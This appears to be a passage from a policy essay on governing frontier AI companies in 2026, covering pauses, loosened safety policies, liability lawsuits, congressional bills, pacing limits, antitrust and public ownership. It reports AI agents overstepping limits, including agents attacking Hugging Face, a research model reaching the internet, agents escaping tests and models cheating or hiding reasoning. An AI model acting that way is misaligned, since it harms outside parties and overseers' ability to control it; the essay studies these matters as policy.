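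OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are closer to the first case. In August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause must have been expensive, but OpenAI was planning a share sale, and another attack on an outside company could have cost it far more in lawsuits and lost trust.

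OpenAI's changes after the pause may be more informative. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company reported that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and reviews each one before letting staff use it. Rules like these slow down work every week, even after press coverage ends. If OpenAI keeps them when it begins to lose customers because of them, that will be better evidence than the pauses.

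OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn is another mixed case. The company gave up sales while competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. But by mid-November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests, so the delay may have given it a better product to sell. Stronger evidence of commitment to a public mission would be a company refusing to sell a model whose faults hurt only people who weren't its customers, while its rivals were already selling similar models.

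Anthropic came closer to this in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to hack, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Most of the people this protected were not Anthropic's customers, so the restriction is fairly good evidence. But it also brought the company publicity and closer ties with large businesses, and it stayed fully in place for only about two months. In June, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction may also have cost Anthropic less revenue than it appeared to, because the company was renting computers at short notice by the summer and may not have had the capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model.

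An earlier decision hurt Anthropic more obviously. In February 2026, it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic lost business and made a powerful enemy, which few purely commercial companies would choose to do. Yet even this decision brought in customers, because the dispute helped make Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused, so the refusal is still some evidence of its priorities.

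### Promises the companies loosened

In the same month, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped the company's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind and substituted nonbinding plans and targets. Jared Kaplan, one of the co-founders, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to commit alone while its competitors pressed ahead. SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' safety policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

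OpenAI had already made its safety commitments depend on what its competitors did. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety thresholds, allowing it to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that any change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce the change publicly.

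Both changes show that a company can easily loosen a promise it wrote for itself, but not that either company had decided to put profit first. Kaplan's reasoning would make sense even to someone who cared only about safety, if a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to a less careful one. In Gan's model of the race, one company slowing down alone reduces the danger, but only from 75% to 57%. Whether that reduction is worth losing the lead depends on how much good the company could do by keeping it, and Anthropic believes it can do a lot.

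But if competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic could have kept a conditional promise, such as to pause at a stated level of danger if OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to do the same. This would have put Anthropic at almost no disadvantage while the others refused, and if they accepted, it would have been easy to check whether Anthropic kept its promise. If a company loosens a promise because of its rivals, then declines to restore it once they agree, that would show that competition had been an excuse.

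The change also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust an early opportunity to intervene, as it gained the right to choose most of the directors that same month. The trustees did not object publicly. They may have agreed with Kaplan, objected in private, or thought the matter outside their role. It would be unfair to expect a new majority to overturn a policy within days, particularly when the trustees had not yet filled all their seats. Still, there is no public example of the Trust using its powers against the founders' wishes. Such powers can influence people without being used, but outsiders could not tell this apart from the powers having no effect.

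### What the resignations add

David Robinson and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, had seen more of how these structures work than any outside lawyer. Their resignations are good evidence that they were sincere but weaker evidence about the companies, because thousands of their colleagues stayed, including some who also take the risk of extinction seriously, such as Evan Hubinger.

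It would help to know whether either man had raised a specific objection with the directors or trustees, and what happened next. If Coxon's warning never reached Anthropic's trustees, they need better information. If they agreed with him but couldn't act, they need more power. If they disagreed with him, changing the company's structure wouldn't have kept him there.

Resignations can also weaken the structure that people are resigning over. Anthropic's employees have a vote on whether to overrule the Trust, and they lose it when they leave. If the most worried employees resign and the company replaces them with less worried people, the founders will find it easier to win that vote.

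## Ways of steering the AI industry

Company charters rely on directors, trustees and employees who choose to put the public first. Governments can instead change what a company gains or loses by neglecting people outside it, regardless of who runs the company. Proposals range from lawsuits after an accident to public ownership of AI labs.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes other people. In the earlier example of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a $10 million safeguard would have saved outsiders an expected $25 million a year but the developer only $3.5 million, so the developer didn't buy it. If victims could recover losses in court, the developer would need to expect to compensate them for only about 26% of the damage for the safeguard to be worth buying.

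California is trying this with laws it already has. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is the economists' point about externalities. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted to investigators that there were more than 80.

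In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026) that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. That may be true, but it is a better argument for suing the other labs as well than for not suing OpenAI.

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000, far less than OpenAI probably spent investigating the attack. If it counted a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the violations, but profits from a test that went wrong are hard to calculate. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money.

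Two proposals in Congress could make such cases easier to win, though neither is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

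Liability law appeals to people who see unsafe AI as an externality, and accelerationists have less reason to oppose it than they do most regulation, since it doesn't require officials to approve models in advance. It works worst for the biggest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. Compulsory insurance would help with accidents somewhat larger than the developer could pay for, but a large enough accident could also bankrupt the insurer.

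### Inspection and approval

Inspectors can stop some accidents before anyone needs to sue. In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan for pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he turned to legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants the law to do:

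1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a model's release, and can also block its training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement.
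5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Compulsory tests change the race between the two chatbot companies described earlier, in which a company that skipped the tests earned $14 million because it reached customers first. If a company can't sell a model until the tests are done, it can't get ahead by skipping them. It also matters that the requirement covers internal use, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and had not been sold.

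Amodei previously wanted less regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay, he accepts Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real ones, and Anthropic asked only for disclosure. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft designs and can ground them. He would let it block models only because of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

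The bill that Anthropic was privately circulating in October was weaker. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) says the draft would arguably have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. A model likely to repeat the Hugging Face attack might well have stayed below the threshold, since Amodei called the economic damage from that attack minimal. Amodei's November principles mention no such figure, so the next bill that Anthropic pays lobbyists to support will be better evidence of what it wants than the draft or the principles.

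By December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
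| What a model must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Can the regulator limit the pace of progress? | Not specifically | Not specifically | Yes |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place. Leaving those laws in place is a big change. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). A Senate draft would have combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,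 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) instead calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

State laws matter because states have been quicker to act. California passed SB 53, its frontier AI safety law, in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI policy elsewhere.

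Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects President Trump to veto anything they pass, and they would need two thirds of each house to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing. Meanwhile, the White House's new AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

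The European Union already has stronger formal powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) explains that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, over agents that had escaped from tests. But some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission cannot punish a company for losing control of a model while building it.

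### What an approval office could get wrong

Accelerationists expect officials to block useful technology because officials get blamed for accidents but not for delayed cures. This worry has some force, because a test that catches most dangerous models can still block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose 2 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also fails 5% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, the regulator blocks 1.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, so nearly three quarters of the blocked models are safe. If blocking a safe model costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, the test is worth having only if the average dangerous model would do more than about $2.7 billion of damage.

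A chatbot that could help somebody start a pandemic easily meets that standard, but one that flatters people probably doesn't. The argument therefore supports regulating a short list of severe dangers, like Amodei's, much better than having no regulator.

A government can also abuse the power to approve models. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands over Claude, the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Under a licensing law, officials might have threatened to delay its next model instead. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and courts could review those decisions. But when companies release new models every few weeks, a developer that wins its case after six months has already lost most of the benefit of releasing its model.

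The other problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, when tests designed for today's models may miss what matters. This is the accelerationists' argument that regulators are too crude, and Hashim, who supports the bill, considers the delay its biggest flaw. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

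### Agreeing to slow down

Unlike tests of individual models, a limit on the pace of development would apply to all the competing companies. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent it on alignment. Many employees of frontier AI companies and Pachocki at OpenAI also want a coordinated slowdown. Andreessen and other accelerationists oppose it because they think delay leads to deaths, while Couldry wants companies to stop developing such models altogether.

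Amodei's suggested speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily begun waiting 14 days after it finishes training each model before using it this way. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

The effect of a 14-day wait would grow if AI research sped up. Suppose a company now needs 60 days to develop a new model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The wait extends the first cycle from 60 days to 74. By the tenth cycle, the research takes only 4.5 days, so the wait makes that cycle about four times as long. Without the wait, the company could in theory develop an unlimited number of models within 240 days, but the wait limits it to at most one every 14 days.

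The 14-day wait helps only if somebody can find a serious fault in that time. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly greater" capability. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to judge the improvements together.

AI companies that agree among themselves to limit development may break American competition law, which forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they supply because customers usually end up paying more for less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case looks weak if speeches are the main evidence, since several people can favour the same policy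 without having agreed to anything. But it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of meetings about the pace of AI development.

The subscribers' worry is reasonable, because in Gan's model of the race, the shared rule that makes catastrophe much less likely is the one that maximises the companies' joint payoff, which a cartel would also choose. Under that rule, customers wait more than four extra years for the benefits of the best models. Most would presumably accept the delay to avoid a catastrophe, but a court in a competition case isn't set up to weigh safety against it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect public safety.

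Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can hold safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. They could both be right, because companies can share a method for detecting hidden reasoning without discussing how fast each plans to expand, while a joint limit on speed is legally much riskier. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

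A law that sets the pace of AI development would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies don't have to agree with one another to obey it. It would also bind a company that refused to join an agreement, and Amodei warns that one defector is enough to put the public at risk. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit the growth of AI models' capabilities or the inputs companies use to build them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

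How the regulator limited progress would affect which companies came out ahead. If it let every company improve by the same percentage each year, the leader would stay ahead permanently, which would suit Anthropic very well. If it set one ceiling for all companies, slower ones could catch up, but more companies could then build the most dangerous models.

### Rivals abroad

Probably the strongest objection to pacing is that a country that slows its own companies may only give the lead to another country. This objection applies equally to socialist and capitalist governments. Amodei's answer is to slow development at home while making it harder for China to catch up. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power remotely, protect model weights from theft, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger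 model's answers.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can delay up to nine months for safety work without falling behind. Controls that extended the lead to 15 months would allow a 15-month delay. The lead may also last longer than this suggests, because a rival that relies on copying has less to copy when the leader slows down.

But some chips still reach China despite the controls. In December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he said he hadn't known. The controls could also make Amodei's third step harder, because the Chinese government has little reason to join a slowdown if it sees it as a way to keep China in second place. Amodei praises the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline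 for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

An agreement would need a way to check compliance. Large training runs require data centres that satellites can see and that use as much power as a city, so the largest projects would be difficult to hide. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a known data centre was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

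### Who owns the laboratories

Regulation tries to restrain the profit motive of AI companies' owners without removing it. Socialists and many post-growth economists would rather change who owns the companies. A public laboratory could delay a model without losing money for shareholders, and could work on things that don't sell, such as making models' reasoning easier to check. Public institutions in Switzerland have built a useful model, Apertus.

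Building a frontier model as a public project would be much more expensive. Anthropic's commitments that fall due within a year, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, come to $70.7 billion. The annual budget of CERN, the usual example of international public science, is less than $2 billion. Together, governments could afford the larger sum, but voters would have to prefer it to hospitals or tax cuts. A state that had spent so much to lead in AI would also probably be under a good deal of pressure to stay ahead.

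Others want AI to be a commons, a resource that its users manage under rules they set themselves. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had run this way for generations. Musicians could similarly pool their recordings and license them only to developers who accepted their terms. This would address Couldry's complaint that companies treat people's work as free. Successful commons, however, usually have clear boundaries and ways to punish members who break the rules.

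Once a model's weights are public, no regulator can recall it, so opening the most capable models to everyone conflicts with giving a government the power to block them. A commons might still work for data or for weaker models.

Governments could also take shares in private AI companies, much as the United States acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. If a government owned a fifth of an AI company, the public would receive a fifth of the dividends. But a safety rule that cut the company's value by $10 billion would then cost the treasury $2 billion, giving the government a reason to prefer a weaker rule. Ministers could use voting shares to insist on caution, but also to demand surveillance tools. Having an independent fund hold the shares and pay the income directly to citizens would reduce these temptations, though the fund would have little influence over what the company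 built.

The three main bills in Congress would regulate private developers but wouldn't do any of this. A socialist can fairly object to their premise that private companies should build the technology.

### Caps on energy and computing

Post-growth economists favour limits on the total resources an industry may use. A cap on data centres' electricity would prevent the rebound effect described earlier, because more efficient machines could no longer raise total consumption. If people wanted more queries than the electricity allowed, the price of a query would rise until demand matched supply.

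A cap on electricity discourages waste by making it expensive. But the limited electricity would go to whoever paid most for it, which wouldn't always be whoever had the most useful work to do. An advertising company might outbid a hospital. A government could reserve some electricity for hospitals, but it would then need to make many more of the detailed decisions that Hayek thought officials make badly.

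Resource caps overlap with pacing, because training frontier models takes enormous amounts of computing power. The SAFE AI Act's bounds on "inputs" could include computing power, which would make them close to a post-growth policy, although the bill has a Republican sponsor and its purpose is to keep AI under control. A fixed cap on computing power would become less effective as a safety measure over time. If better methods doubled what a company could do with the same chips each year, after three years it could do eight times as much without exceeding the cap.

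A charge on AI capacity would be more flexible than a cap, but Pinter finds that a small charge in one industry can make people better off while the same charge in another makes them worse off. One reason is that the charge also changes how much companies invest elsewhere. He adds that reducing the total amount of cheating by AI agents doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose a charge removes ten hours of cheating at video game studios but adds four at companies that write software for power stations, where each hour is five times as dangerous. Total cheating falls by six hours, but the added danger is twice the danger removed. Taxing all AI at one rate would therefore be a poor way to make it safer, and a regulator who wanted to set different rates would need to know a lot about each industry. Pinter also finds that people can be better off if firms together shift a little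 spending from AI capacity to verification. A government could encourage this by letting companies deduct from the charge what they spend on checking their agents.

### Sharing the income

Taxes on AI companies could fund payments to people who lose work, an idea with some support inside the industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei suggests wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he thinks governments will probably need to support many people's incomes in the long term. They could do this through a universal basic income, financed by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments.

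AI profits would have to become enormous before a tax on them could give people enough to live on. An additional 20% tax on $1 trillion of profits would raise $200 billion, or about $750 a year for each American adult. Paying every adult $12,000 a year at that rate would require nearly $16 trillion of profits, about half the size of the current American economy. Amodei expects growth fast enough to create such a tax base, but displaced workers may need help well before then.

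A tax could also slow the race, depending on its design. A tax that took the same share of every company's profits would hardly change their choices, because winning would still be worth just as much relative to losing. A windfall tax that rose steeply for the largest winner would reduce the reward for being first. In Gan's formula, a company in a three-way race accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the danger by about 8.3%. If a tax cut the winner's share of the industry's after-tax value from a half to a quarter, the company would accept the delay for a reduction of about 4.5%. Andreessen would object that such a tax also reduces the reward for inventing anything, and that people already gain when technology makes goods cheaper. Investors might also move to a country without the tax, which again raises the problem of rivals abroad.

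Theorists of gradual disempowerment object that people living on such payments or accounts depend on a government that no longer needs their work. Redistribution is therefore more secure if it begins while people can still strike and win elections. Amodei says Anthropic intends to provide substantial funding for its proposals on job losses, but the frontier AI bills in Congress deal with safety and leave incomes to other legislation.

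### Where opponents can work together

Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and few socialists would disagree. Their dispute has been over who inspects the companies. Karpf doubts that evaluators without legal powers could restrain the company they work in, and the World Socialist Web Site objects to companies choosing their own evaluators. Government evaluators with a legal right of access, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, would largely address both objections. Amodei's principles also allow for such evaluators, so he and people who want to abolish his company could support the same clause.

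Some accelerationists might accept the publication of incident reports. Jezos and bayeslord object that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, which is a reason to publish the reports so that customers, engineers and rivals can all use them. Markets also can't punish a dangerous developer if nobody knows about its accidents. Land, by contrast, would see inspectors as another instance of the Human Security System.

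The agreement would become harder to keep once the inspectors reported. If the inspectors found that a model hid its reasoning, Amodei would want the developer to fix the problem before continuing, while Couldry would see another reason to stop. If they found nothing wrong, Amodei would want the model released so that people could benefit from it. Couldry would still object that a private company had trained it on other people's work without paying them, and a post-growth economist would ask how much electricity it used.
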